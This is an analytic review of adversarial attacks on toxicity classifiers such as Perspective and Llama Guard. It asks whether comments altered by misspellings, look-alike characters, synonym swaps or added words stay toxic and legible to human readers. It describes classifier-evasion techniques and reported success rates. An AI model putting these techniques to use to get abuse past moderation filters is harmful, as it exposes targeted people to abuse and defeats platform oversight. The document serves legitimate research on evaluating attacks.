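# Whether Perturbed Toxic Text Stays Toxic to Human Readers

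## What an attack on a toxicity classifier claims to show

A toxicity classifier is software that scores how abusive a piece of text is, usually an online comment. Publishers and platforms choose a threshold and flag any text that scores above it. People who write abuse have a reason to evade the flag, so researchers imitate them by slightly altering a toxic comment (the seed comment) and checking whether it is still flagged. The alteration is called a perturbation, and the whole procedure is called an adversarial attack.

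When a toxicity classifier gives an altered comment a low score, the score is an error only if the comment is still abusive, and that depends on how readers understand it. Researchers can check the score in a fraction of a second, but to check how readers understand the comment they have to recruit some and ask them. The study that opened this line of work did not do so.

### From comment to score to decision

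Much of the research has used Perspective, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, opened in 2017. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion, so the definition depends partly on how readers would react. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that the people who labelled Perspective's training comments followed a looser rule, under which either rudeness or the expected effect on the discussion was enough for the label.

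*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes the toxicity model that Jigsaw launched in December 2021 for ten languages other than English. The model receives a comment as bytes, the numeric codes that stand for characters. At each position it weighs blocks of one to four bytes and combines them into something like word fragments. A stack of transformer layers (the design behind most current language models) relates the fragments to one another, and a final step turns the result into a single score between 0 and 1. The model learned to score toxicity from 38 million training records that human annotators had labelled. Many other classifiers cut text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Misspellings throw these classifiers off more easily, because a misspelt insult no longer matches the pieces that the model learned to associate with insults.

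Perspective's documentation, as quoted in a GitHub discussion, describes the score as the probability that a reader would perceive the comment as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues dispute that interpretation, arguing that the score tracks neither the severity of a comment nor the agreement among annotators. Jigsaw also normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic, unlike any real comment section. A score of 0.9 therefore can't be taken to mean that nine in ten readers would object.

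Whoever runs the system chooses the threshold that turns a score into a decision. Coral's *Toxic Comments*, an older help page for commenting software used by news sites, gives a default of 0.8. A commenter whose comment exceeds it gets a warning and a chance to rewrite. If the new version still exceeds the threshold, it goes to a moderator instead of being published. Researchers have often used 0.7 or some other figure, frequently without reporting it. A comment that scores 0.75 counts as toxic at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.8, so whether an attack succeeds depends partly on the threshold chosen.

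Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw also retrained the model over the years without version numbers, so nobody can now rerun the early attacks against the system they targeted. Whether perturbed text stays toxic to human readers will still matter after the shutdown, because attacks on other classifiers raise the same question.

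### Three kinds of perturbation

In *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2024) use altered spellings in an attack they call ToxicTrap. They argue that the classifier does not recognise the altered word, while a person easily corrects it back to the original, so the meaning survives. The claim about people is a prediction, and how far it holds must depend on how heavily the spelling is altered.

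Some attacks replace whole words instead of altering their spelling, usually with words that a program has proposed as near-synonyms. In ToxicTrap's opening example, the classifier scores "The village idiot" as 92.83% toxic, but only 0.066% after a different insult replaces "idiot". Few people would dispute that this is a classifier error. But the programs that propose replacements rely partly on which words appear in similar contexts, and such words can differ in meaning.

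Adding words to a seed comment leaves all of its original text in place but can change its meaning. A friendly phrase added after an insult may leave the comment insulting, but a "not" added before the insult negates it.

In an automated attack, a program makes these changes by trial and error. It keeps each change that lowers the toxicity score and stops once the classifier labels the text harmless. Researchers add constraints, which are automatic rules that the altered text must satisfy for the attack to count as successful. ToxicTrap's constraints limit the share of words changed to 10%, require each replacement to be the same part of speech as the original word, and set a minimum similarity score between the old text and the new. None of these constraints tests whether the result would still offend anybody.

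### The 2017 attack on Perspective

The usual starting point is *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017). Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues took nine sample phrases from Perspective's demonstration website in its first months and misspelt the insulting words or broke them up with punctuation or spaces. The phrases' toxicity scores fell from between 79% and 91% to between 2% and 20%. One phrase, which told anyone who disagreed about climate change "you're an idiot", dropped from 84% to 20% with one extra letter.

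The paper defines a successful example as a modified phrase that keeps the same highly abusive language as the original, and it concludes that the changes lowered the toxicity scores while "preserving the intended meaning". It reports no test of this on readers. That is a little odd, because the paper itself recounts that Jigsaw built the classifier by asking panels of ten people to rate comments from "very toxic" to "very healthy".

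The claim is easy to accept for these nine phrases, because anyone who knows the word "idiot" will recognize it with one extra letter. But the evidence is the authors' own judgement of short phrases that they altered by hand, already knowing what each was supposed to say. That gives little support to the same claim about a program that generates thousands of altered comments no one has read.

In a second, less noticed experiment, Hosseini and colleagues negated the same nine phrases, mostly by adding "not", so that "you're an idiot" became "you're not an idiot". The scores hardly changed, and the negated phrases still scored between 65% and 84%. The researchers treated these scores as false alarms because the new phrases seemed benign to them. The paper therefore includes a small, legible change that removes an insult. If Perspective had given "you're not an idiot" a score of 5%, no one would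 have said that it had been fooled. But not every negated phrase is clearly benign. "It's not stupid and wrong" could be a defence of something or a half-hearted attack on it, and the paper doesn't report how readers understood that phrase either.

### Counting successes

Nine examples show that a weakness exists. To say how large it is, later studies report an attack success rate:

attack success rate = (attacked seed comments for which the attack found a version that the classifier calls harmless) ÷ (all attacked seed comments)

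Bespalov and colleagues attack only the toxic seed comments that the classifier had already flagged correctly, because a classifier can't be fooled into a mistake it is already making. They report success rates above 98% on these comments against classifiers that assign several labels at once, such as insult and threat.

Hosseini and colleagues gave no such rate, but one can be calculated from their scores. With a threshold of 0.7, all nine originals count as toxic and all nine altered versions as harmless, so the rate is 9 out of 9. Coral's rule flags only comments that score above 0.8, which excludes three of the originals and makes the rate 6 out of 6. Both rates are 100%, but neither is strong evidence about comments in general.

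Other papers use the same name for different quantities. *TextDecepter* (2020), which presents an attack on text classifiers generally, subtracts the classifier's accuracy after the attack from its accuracy before. If a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 texts right before an attack and 180 after, the difference is 72 percentage points, but the attack flipped 80% of the 900 texts that were classified correctly. In *TaeBench* (2024), Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues collect altered comments that fooled one set of classifiers and try them on others. Their rate of 77.22% against Llama Guard, a moderation model from Meta, is a share of 38,539 altered texts, not of seed comments, so a seed with many surviving versions can count for more than a seed with one. Comparing these figures requires recalculating them on the same basis.

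They do have something in common: one can compute every one of them without showing a single text to a human being.

### How a success can be empty

An altered comment can get past the classifier because nobody can read it. If readers cannot recover the words, they cannot take offence at them, and a low score is defensible by Perspective's own definition. In a related test, Lees and colleagues swapped letters in a set of English comments for look-alike characters, sometimes dropping vowels altogether, and raised the chance of a swap from 0 to 50% per letter. Every model they tested got worse as the rate went up. Some of that decline is surely a weakness of the models, but at the highest rates, some may be due to comments becoming unreadable. When Lees and colleagues trained their own model further on comments altered at 30%, it recovered its full accuracy. This suggests that the altered characters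 still carried the information at that rate, but it does not prove that a person scrolling past could understand the comments.

An altered comment can also be readable but no longer offensive. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, the original comment complains of "incompetent idiots" running Seattle, and the altered version has "capable geeks" running it instead. The target classifier correctly labeled the new version benign, but this still counted as a successful attack. Zhu and colleagues therefore require a valid example to fool the classifier, remain toxic, be reasonably grammatical and look like something a person wrote.

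There is reason to expect cases like this whenever a program alters the text, because it selects changes that lower the toxicity score. Removing the insult from an insulting comment is a reliable way to lower its score, whether the classifier is good or bad. Constraints are meant to prevent this, and how well they do so has to be tested for each attack.

In both situations the classifier may be right that the text is harmless, but whether an altered comment is still toxic depends on who reads it. A half-legible insult can still hurt someone who has seen the word often enough to guess it. Readers also disagree about unaltered text. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) found that people's ratings varied with their own experience of harassment, whether they belonged to a frequently targeted group, and their attitude to filtering.

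Developers add successful attacks to the classifier's training data, labelled "toxic", to make it more robust. If "capable geeks" is wrongly counted as a successful attack, this trains the classifier to flag a compliment as abuse.

### A worked example

In an invented example, the classifier flags 100 insulting seed comments, and readers agree with it on every one, though real readers would not quite do so. For 80 of them, an attack finds an altered version that the classifier labels harmless, so the attack success rate is 80 ÷ 100, or 80%.

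Now people read the 80 altered comments. Ten are too garbled to read. Another ten are readable but no longer insulting. The other 60 are readable and still insulting, so they are the classifier's real errors. The still-toxic share is 60 of the 80 texts that fooled the classifier, or 75%. The corrected success rate is 60 of the 100 seed comments attacked, or 60%. Multiplying the original success rate by the still-toxic share gives the same result: 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60.

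The denominator matters as much here as before. "75% still toxic" and "60% success" may describe the same experiment, and neither figure means the classifier misses 60% of insults in ordinary use, where most people are not attacking it.

The classifier may also be weaker than the corrected figure suggests. The attack stops at the first version that passes, so more searching might have turned up a readable and still insulting version for some of the 20 seed comments with empty successes. This attack demonstrated 60 genuine successes and left those 20 unproven. The size of the correction varies with the attack and the readers. When Zhu and colleagues had annotators judge a sample of raw attack output, a little under 89% was still toxic.

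## What has to survive: meaning, label, offence and naturalness

When researchers don't ask readers about an altered comment, they count it as toxic on the strength of an argument, which usually runs like this:

1. The seed comment is toxic.
2. The altered comment means the same as the seed comment.
3. Comments that mean the same are equally toxic.
4. So the altered comment is toxic, and a classifier that calls it harmless has made a mistake.

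The conclusion follows if all three premises are true, but any of them can be false.

The seed comment may not be toxic to begin with. Its label normally comes from a handful of annotators, and other readers may disagree with them. Classifiers also misjudge comments. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* cites "The stupid tongue! :D Cutest thing", which Perspective scored far higher than human raters did. If a dataset labelled a comment like that "toxic" and an attack lowered its score, the attack would have corrected an error.

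The altered comment may not mean what the seed comment meant, as with "you're not an idiot" and the "capable geeks" running Seattle.

Comments with the same meaning may also differ in toxicity. "You're an idiot" and "you're not very intelligent" make roughly the same claim about a person, but "idiot" adds contempt.

If an attack changes a comment's meaning, there is no longer a reason to assume that the comment is toxic, but it may still be. For example, changing "you're an idiot" to "you're a liar" alters the meaning, but the comment is still abusive.

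### An argument borrowed from images

Researchers borrowed the argument from work on image classifiers, where it is much safer. In the standard example, a classifier recognises a picture of a panda but confidently labels it a gibbon after someone adds noise too faint to see. Nobody needs to ask viewers whether the picture still shows a panda. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Elephant in the Room* that an altered image that looks like the original generally deserves the same label.

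Text has no equivalent of invisible noise, because any change to a sentence appears on the page. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) distinguishes two senses in which researchers still use the word "imperceptible". Some attacks aim for visual imperceptibility, where the new text looks much like the original, and others aim for semantic imperceptibility, where it has the same meaning.

A perturbed text can look similar to the original and still have a different label. Xu and colleagues, who studied classifiers that sort film and restaurant reviews into positive and negative, give the example of a review in which replacing "good" with "tolerable" changes the opinion. The researchers therefore require an attack to preserve the label, as well as fool the classifier, stay similar to the original and read fluently. Without the label requirement an attack would be trivial, since a program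 could replace "amazing" with "awful" and claim a success when the classifier changed its answer. They offer automatic measures for the other requirements but none for this one, because whether a text keeps its label is "inherently a human decision".

The 2019 survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* had already made a similar complaint. An adversarial example defeats its purpose if the alteration changes the correct label as well as the classifier's output, and few of the surveyed attacks guarded against this.

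### Four types of constraint

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) defines a successful adversarial example as an altered text that fools the model and satisfies every constraint the researcher has chosen. It sorts the constraints that different attacks impose into four types and illustrates them with a line of Shakespeare, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

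A semantics constraint requires the altered text to keep the original's meaning, so changing Shakespeare's "a summer's day" to "a winter's day" breaks it. A grammaticality constraint rules out new errors, such as "Shall I compares thee". An overlap constraint limits how much the two texts may differ as strings of characters, for instance by capping the number of single-character edits between them. A non-suspicion constraint requires the text to look unmodified. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" keeps the meaning and the grammar, but a reader who knows that Shakespeare never used "gonna" may suspect tampering.

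No attack has to satisfy all four. Morris and colleagues note that misspelling attacks do not aim for correct grammar and paraphrase attacks do not aim for overlap with the original text.

Most of these constraints have little to do with whether a toxic comment still offends. An insult can be ungrammatical and still offend. "You're not an idiot" would pass most overlap limits because it differs from "you're an idiot" by one short word. A comment can also look unmodified because the attack has turned it into an ordinary polite remark. Only the semantics constraint bears directly on toxicity, and only if comments with the same meaning get the same label.

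### Same meaning, different label

Morris and colleagues state that assumption and give a case where it fails. Suppose a classifier has to decide whether a passage is in Modern or Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with its synonym "wherefore" may keep the meaning, but "wherefore" was much more common centuries ago. The correct label therefore changes from Modern to Early Modern, and a classifier that changes its answer accordingly is correct.

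They present this as a hypothetical exception. Toxicity may be a more ordinary one. In the "wherefore" example, the label depends on the choice of words as well as their meaning, and the same is often true of toxicity. Jigsaw's definition covers rude and disrespectful comments, and rudeness depends largely on wording. A program that replaces a rude word with a polite synonym can satisfy a strict semantics constraint while removing the toxicity.

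Meaning preservation and validity are therefore different properties, and a comment can have either without the other. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) call an altered text valid if people perceive the same property of interest in it as in the original. When the task is classification, that property is the label. Some invented alterations of "You're an idiot" show the possible combinations:

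| Altered version | Same meaning? | Still toxic? |
|---|---|---|
| "You're an idiiot" | Yes | Yes |
| "You're a liar" | No | Yes |
| "You're not very intelligent" | Roughly | Arguably not |
| "You're not an idiot" | No | No |

A strict semantics constraint would reject "You're a liar", even though a classifier would be wrong to label it harmless. The same constraint might accept "You're not very intelligent", for which a low toxicity score is at least defensible. Requiring perturbed text to keep its meaning can therefore exclude real classifier errors and count defensible scores as errors.

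Exact meaning matters when the writer wants to make a specific accusation. Replacing "idiot" with "liar", for example, changes what a comment says about its target. But to test whether a classifier misjudged a toxic comment, the altered text needs to keep its toxic label, not its exact meaning.

### A label and a degree of offence

Toxicity comes in degrees, which a yes-or-no label does not record. Zhu and colleagues present "Because Sword is an [sic] knucklehead!" as a good alteration of the seed comment "Because Sword is an imbecile!" because, they say, the meaning has not changed. Both versions are insults, but "knucklehead" is gentler, and some people say it with affection. The altered comment keeps its toxic label but is probably less offensive, so a somewhat lower toxicity score would be fair.

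How much this matters depends on how close the seed comment was to the threshold for being labelled toxic. One comment in *Designing Toxic Content Classification* calls somebody "a weirdo making memes online all day like a little lunatic". Of its five raters, two found it very toxic, one moderately toxic, one slightly toxic and one not toxic. For a yes-or-no label, the researchers counted a comment as toxic if its median rating was "moderately toxic" or higher, so this one only just qualifies. If an alteration had led the rater who chose "moderately toxic" to choose "slightly toxic" instead, the comment would have lost its label, even with the other four ratings unchanged. A much nastier comment could lose more of its force and still be labelled toxic.

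A study that reports only labels can miss a large loss of offence in severe comments and exaggerate a small loss in borderline ones. If readers rate both the seed comments and the altered versions on a graded scale, their ratings can show how much offence was lost.

### Does the text have to look natural?

Researchers disagree about whether an altered comment must also look natural, like something a person wrote. Dyrmishi and colleagues say it must. They argue that fake news, phishing and hate speech all ultimately target people, so a text that gets past the classifier must still have its intended effect on readers. A phishing email with awkward vocabulary and grammar may get through the filter but fail because the recipient suspects that a computer wrote it. Their argument concerns attacks on systems in which people check or read what the software lets through.

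Zhu and colleagues also require naturalness, but their reason is that a language model can easily detect unnatural text. A platform could presumably filter out such text without human help. But they told annotators to accept anything a human could plausibly have written, including "internet language" that breaks the rules of school grammar.

In other work, an attack must also be hard to notice. The 2019 survey argued that misspellings and broken syntax make poor attacks on real systems because people and grammar checkers spot them easily. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) requires that people not easily notice any alteration, but accepts automatic measures in place of human readers because asking people is inefficient and expensive.

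Morris and colleagues think the requirement depends on the setting. A sentence that would raise no suspicion in a kindergartner's homework might raise suspicion in an academic paper. Some audiences also don't mind visible alterations. People who download an illegally distributed PDF may know that someone has altered it, but they don't care as long as the meaning is the same.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) make a broader objection in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* They argue that a person posting an offensive message wants to get past the detection system and convey the malicious meaning, and that hiding the alteration from readers serves neither goal. They rank fooling the detector, preserving the harmful meaning and using few queries to the classifier above keeping the changes small and the text fluent.

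They also think researchers have confused several uses of altered text. Altered comments used as extra training data should be of high quality, and it makes sense to keep the changes small, but comments meant to show what a real attacker could do need not meet that standard. Zhu and colleagues use their collection for both purposes, which may be one reason they require so much of it.

The two sides partly agree. Chen and colleagues concede that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally, and Dyrmishi and colleagues write that the right criteria depend on the use and the threat. Phishing and fake news have to deceive the reader, who may stop believing the text if something seems odd. An insult can hurt without deceiving anyone, even though its target, unlike the people downloading the PDF, is hardly a willing reader. Natural wording would not help an insult past a human moderator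 either, because a moderator who understood it would remove it however well it was written.

For abusive comments, then, Chen and colleagues have the stronger argument, and an altered comment should not have to read naturally to count as toxic. Naturalness still matters because a platform that automatically filters odd text may remove an unnatural insult before anyone sees it. Readers may also take a sentence full of misplaced synonyms for a software fault and not feel insulted. In that case the alteration has damaged the comment's validity, which researchers can detect by asking readers whether the comment is toxic.

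Naturalness is also easy to confuse with looking unmodified. Readers can see that "idiiot" has been altered or mistyped, but few would doubt that a person wrote it. Dyrmishi and colleagues asked participants to choose between "written by a human" and "computer-altered", which leaves no good answer for a comment that a human has altered. This mattered little in their study because they tested only attacks that replace whole words, but it would be a serious problem in a study of respelt insults.

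### Toxic to whom?

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* also measured how often readers disagree. The researchers collected 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan and recruited 17,280 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Five people rated each comment on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic", without seeing the conversation it came from. Participants rated comments in batches of 20.

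All five raters gave the same rating to only 15% of the comments. The median rating was "not at all toxic" for 53% of all comments, and the raters were unanimous on 28% of those, which is just under 15% of the total. So the five almost never agreed on any rating above "not at all toxic", though they could still agree that a comment was toxic and differ over how toxic it was. Even when all five found a comment toxic, they chose identical categories for it, such as insult or threat, in just 0.4% of cases.

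Raters would probably disagree less about comments from an ordinary comment section, because the researchers selected comments by their Perspective scores and took more from the ranges where raters in a pilot had disagreed most. A fifth of the comments scored between 0.7 and 0.8, and only 5% scored 0.9 or above. Disagreement over borderline comments still matters for attacks, because altering a clearly toxic comment may make it borderline.

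Ratings also varied with the raters' backgrounds and experiences. With other traits held constant, the estimated odds of rating a random comment as at least moderately toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for others, and 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic content as for those who had not. They were 1.84 times as high for people who considered religion very important as for those who considered it unimportant. For people who had witnessed toxic content, the odds were only 0.78 times as high as for those who had not, and the researchers suggest that they may have become desensitised. Men and women did not differ significantly.

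These figures compare odds rather than probabilities, so they can sound larger than they are. If 30% of other participants would call a comment toxic, odds 1.64 times as high correspond to about 41%. That difference is still large enough for the label of a borderline, unaltered comment to depend on who is on the panel.

Participants often disagreed with Perspective as well. Among the comments it scored at 0.9 or above, only about half had a median rating of "moderately toxic" or higher. The rest were not necessarily harmless, since the researchers counted "slightly toxic" as benign in this comparison. But a study that selected its seed comments by classifier score alone could start with many that its readers would not call toxic. Bespalov and colleagues reduce this risk by also requiring a "toxic" label from the dataset, although that label is based on the judgment of a few people.

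Readers' answers also depend on what they are asked. Before the main survey, the researchers asked separate groups what they looked for in a "toxic", an "offensive" or a "hateful" comment. "Toxic" drew the broadest range of answers, and about a tenth of that group mentioned off-topic or unconstructive comments. Zhu and colleagues gave their annotators a definition of toxicity that included propaganda and sexually explicit content, neither of which has to be rude to anyone. An altered comment could therefore stay toxic by their definition but not by Jigsaw's.

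*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) notes that the perception of toxicity changes over time and often differs between places and cultures. A label that annotators in one country chose years ago may therefore not match how readers elsewhere judge the text now.

### The human baseline

Because readers disagree, even unaltered comments would score below 100% in a test of validity. The human baseline shows how far below by giving the share of unaltered seed comments that a study's own readers label the same way as the dataset.

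Dyrmishi and colleagues measured the equivalent for film and service reviews. Their participants' labels, positive or negative, matched the dataset's for 88.78% of unaltered reviews and 71.86% of altered ones. The 28% disagreement on altered reviews shouldn't all be attributed to the alterations, because participants also disagreed with the dataset on about 11% of unaltered reviews.

Part of the shortfall is due to chance, because a few annotators are a small sample of possible readers. In another pilot for *Designing Toxic Content Classification*, ten people rated each of 200 comments, and the researchers checked how many ratings it took for the share of raters who found a comment toxic to settle near its final value. Two ratings were enough for 37% of the comments, and five were enough for 78%. A new panel would therefore overturn some labels even if it came from the same population and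 answered the same question. Most studies also use different people and a different question from the dataset's, and some readers will misread a comment or click the wrong button.

The figure for reviews can't serve as a baseline for toxic comments. People can usually tell whether a reviewer liked a film, but they may well disagree more about whether a remark is toxic. Each study has to measure its own baseline, with the same readers and question as for the altered comments.

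In an invented example, an attack succeeds on 100 seed comments. Readers call 85 of the original comments toxic, and 68 of the altered versions. The still-toxic share is 68%, but the alterations account for a net loss of only 17 comments, because readers did not call 15 of the originals toxic. Dividing 68 by 85 suggests that about 80% of the toxicity readers recognised in the originals survived. This is a rough estimate, because readers may find some altered comments toxic after accepting the originals.

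The baseline should come from the seed comments on which the attack succeeded, not from the whole dataset. An attack probably succeeds more often on comments that the classifier only just flagged, and readers may be less sure about those too. A baseline from all seed comments could then be too high, which would make the alterations appear to cause doubts that readers already had.

Naturalness also needs a baseline. Participants in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues suspected that a computer had altered 21.43% of the unaltered reviews, so an attack can match ordinary text without reducing suspicion to zero.

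Having readers check the seed comments first, and discarding any they don't find toxic, raises the baseline but not to 100%. Some borderline comments will pass the check by luck, and a second panel would call fewer of them toxic even if nobody had altered them. If the second panel saw only altered versions, that drop would look like an effect of the alteration. The second panel should therefore read some of the comments unaltered, and no reader should see both versions of the same comment. Dyrmishi and colleagues took that precaution when they asked participants for labels.

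## Whether readers can still make out the words

Readers have to work out what an altered comment says before they can judge whether it is toxic. Legibility is how reliably and easily they can recover the intended words. Researchers who respell insults generally assume that people can still read them, and reading experiments partly support this assumption. People can read badly misspelled words, but usually more slowly, and they occasionally read the wrong word without noticing.

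### What readers go on

Skilled readers use several kinds of information at once. Pelli and Tillman (2007), in *Parts, Wholes, and Context in Reading*, estimated how much three of them contribute by removing each from a murder mystery. They replaced letters with others of a similar outline to remove information about individual letters, alternated capitals and small letters to break up the shape of whole words, and shuffled the words to remove sentence context. Eleven people read the text aloud as the words flashed up one at a time, and the researchers found the fastest rate at which each person still got 80% of the words right.

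Readers averaged 401 words a minute on the intact text. Alternating the case reduced this to 339, shuffling the words to 291, and replacing the letters to 135. Across all the combinations, letters accounted for 62% of reading speed, context for 22% and word shape for 16%. Each added about the same number of words per minute whether or not the others were available. So if an alteration makes the letters unrecognisable, the rest of the sentence can make up only part of the loss.

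Most of the words in an altered comment are usually intact, which still helps readers work out the damaged ones. Pelli and Tillman note that readers can predict the next word of a passage 20 to 35% of the time, and a damaged word gives them more information than a missing one. Context also affects how well people identify single letters. In *Word superiority and sentence superiority effects in post-cued letter-in-string identification*, participants identified the V in OVER more accurately when they saw "HE LOOKS OVER THERE" than when they saw "THERE HE OVER LOOKS".

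Readers can also recognize a misspelled word by its sound, as when they read "stoopid" as "stupid". According to *Nomen est omen*, an eye-tracking study of jumbled words, how hard a word is to read depends on how familiar it is as well as how badly it is jumbled. Readers should therefore be able to recognize "idiot" under heavier distortion than "nincompoop".

### The cost of scrambled letters

A message that circulated online in the early 2000s cited nonexistent Cambridge research to claim that a word stays readable with its letters in any order, as long as the first and last are in the right place. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, which does study language in Cambridge, showed the weakness of this rule by scrambling its own name into "Citonogin and Brian Scenecis Uint". The first and last letters are all in place, but the result is much harder to read than the original message.

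The message was partly right, because readers do tolerate letters in the wrong position. Larson points out in *Rscheearch Shmecsearch*, a post on a Microsoft blog, that scrambling also changes a word's outline. If people can still read the word, they can't be relying mainly on its shape.

Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, measured how much jumbled letters hinder reading by tracking the eye movements of 30 students at the University of Durham as they read 80 sentences. In the altered sentences, the researchers swapped two neighbouring letters in every content word of more than four letters, about 40% of all words.

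| Letters swapped | Example | Words read per minute | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | problem | 255 | – |
| Inside the word | probelm | 227 | 11% |
| At the end | problme | 189 | 26% |
| At the beginning | rpoblem | 163 | 36% |

Rayner and colleagues think these figures understate how much scrambling a whole text hinders reading, because they didn't scramble the short words. The students answered comprehension questions accurately, but half said they hadn't understood a few words. Missing a few words matters in abusive comments, where one word may be the whole insult.

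Replacing letters disrupts reading more than moving them, because the reader loses the original letters. Rayner and colleagues describe a 1975 experiment in which replacing letters inside a word with similar-looking ones ("pncblem") doubled reading time, while replacing letters at the beginning with dissimilar ones ("fyoblem") quadrupled it. Comprehension also suffered, except when the replacements were inside the word and looked like the originals.

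### Digits, symbols and accents

A digit that looks like the letter it replaces is a milder kind of replacement. In *R34D1NG W0RD5 W1TH NUMB3R5*, Perea, Duñabeitia and Carreiras (2008) tested Spanish speakers who had never learned this style of writing. They flashed a string of characters for 50 milliseconds, too briefly for participants to consciously notice, and then showed a normally spelt string. Participants had to decide as quickly as possible whether the second string was a word.

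People decide faster about a word if the string shown before it was the same word, and a version with digits helped almost as much. In the first experiment, with 28 students, decisions took an average of 651 milliseconds after MATERIAL and 655 after M4T3R14L, but 668 after a version with the wrong letters. In the second, with 24 students, the corresponding times were 558, 563 and 607. The differences of 4 and 5 milliseconds between the normal and digit versions were too small to distinguish from chance.

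These results show that people very quickly treat a digit as the letter it resembles. But the words participants responded to were always spelled normally, so the experiments did not measure how long it takes to read a visible sentence full of digits.

*Eye movements when reading words with $YMβOL$ and NUM83R5* (2009) reports a later experiment with visible sentences, in which digits slowed readers more than letter-like symbols did, especially at the beginning of a word. Even this was a fairly favourable test, because the sentences were all in capitals, and digits look more like capitals than like lowercase letters.

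Readers' tolerance seems to come partly from the shapes of the characters. Kinoshita and Lagoutaris, in *Priming by NUMB3R5 Does Not Involve Top-Down Feedback*, found that look-alike digits helped people as much with single letters as with three-letter words. Readers may therefore recognize the letter a digit stands for even in a word they don't know well.

Extra accents interfere less with reading, since the original letter is still there. In *Rëâdīńg wõrdš wîth ōrńåmêńtš*, Duñabeitia, Perea and Labusch (2023) showed 44 Spanish speakers five-letter words for three quarters of a second, sometimes with stray accents on at least three letters. Participants then chose which of two letters had been in the word. They answered equally fast with or without the accents, and their accuracy fell only from 96% to 94.7%. The researchers conclude that filters for inappropriate language should account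 for such spellings. Spotting a letter is easier than understanding a comment, but accents like these probably wouldn't hide an insult from many people.

### Recovery, effort and preference

These experiments measured different things, and researchers need to distinguish at least three measures of legibility. Recovery is whether readers can identify the intended words. Effort is how much time and attention they need. Preference is which of two versions they consider more legible.

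An altered text can pass one test and fail another. The Durham students understood most of what they read when the first letters had changed places, but they read 36% more slowly. A word can also be easy to read but fail on recovery. If an altered "man" looks like "ban", readers will clearly see the wrong word. Preference only compares two versions, so the preferred one may still be unreadable, or both may be readable.

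Readers' ability to recover the words matters most for deciding whether a classifier made an error, since an insult that takes an extra second to read is still an insult. The effort of reading matters when it makes people give up, which probably happens sooner with a stranger's comment on a news site than in an experiment with comprehension questions.

### Recovering whole sentences

Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019), in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, asked six university employees and students, all with native or near-native English, to write out the original sentences behind altered ones. A program had given each character a set probability, up to 80%, of being replaced. The replacement was either the same letter with an added accent, another variant of the letter, or any character that looked similar. Each condition had between 60 and 120 sentences.

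The researchers calculated readers' error rate by counting the single-character edits needed to turn each answer into the original and dividing by the length of the longer text. Accents had almost no effect on this rate, whether the program altered 40% or 80% of the letters. Readers recovered 75% of the accented sentences exactly, compared with 72.5% of the unaltered ones, but their error rate was slightly higher on the accented sentences, perhaps because more of those happened to contain quotation marks, which were easy to miscopy. Readers miscopied even unaltered text, so legibility needs a human baseline for the same reason that toxicity labels do.

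With the other two methods, errors rose steadily as the program altered more characters. Look-alike characters caused the most errors, partly because they could turn one letter into another, such as "h" into "b", and also affected numbers, which readers can seldom guess from context. Readers still got an average of at least 93% of characters right in every condition, including those with 80% of characters altered.

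That is impressive, but a character error rate is a poor guide to whether an insult survived. If a reader recovers "You're being really dumb today" as "You're being really numb today", only one character in 30 is wrong, an error rate of about 3%, but the insult is gone. The test sentences were also ordinary prose, with published examples about a law professor, a car plant and a share price. For harmful messages, *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026) reports that readers recognised over 86% of those that automated systems almost always missed.

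### Judging single words

To train a model to predict legibility, Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023), in *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, collected about 30,000 judgements from 150 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. For each judgement, a person saw two altered versions of the same word, without the original, and said whether the first was more legible, the second was more legible, both were equally legible or neither was legible. Choosing one version implied that it was legible but left the other's legibility unknown.

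The researchers made the pairs harder over three rounds by making the two versions more alike. Three people judged each pair in the test set. All three gave the same answer on 49.1% of pairs, and at least two agreed on 92.7%. If they had picked among the four answers at random, at least two would have agreed 62.5% of the time. So people share a sense of what is legible, but they often disagree about close cases.

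The best model was built from software that reads text in images. It scored 0.91 out of 1 on F1 for telling legible versions from illegible ones. F1 combines the share of the model's "legible" verdicts that are right with the share of legible versions it finds. Calling every version legible would have scored 0.68. About 9% of the versions the model accepted had been illegible to people. It also picked the version people preferred in 86% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

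The model did best where people agreed, with an F1 score of 0.96 when all three annotators gave the same answer and 0.85 when only two did. It scored 0.73 on words with more than 40% of their letters replaced. Researchers who use such a model to filter heavily altered comments will therefore let in more illegible text than they would expect from its overall score.

Seth and colleagues also tried to predict legibility from the program settings that controlled what share of letters was replaced and how closely each replacement matched the original. This did no better than calling everything legible, although it picked the preferred version 74% of the time. Heavier alteration usually makes a word harder to read, but there is no fixed amount at which words become illegible. A constraint that only caps the number of changed characters will therefore accept some unreadable words and reject some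 clear ones.

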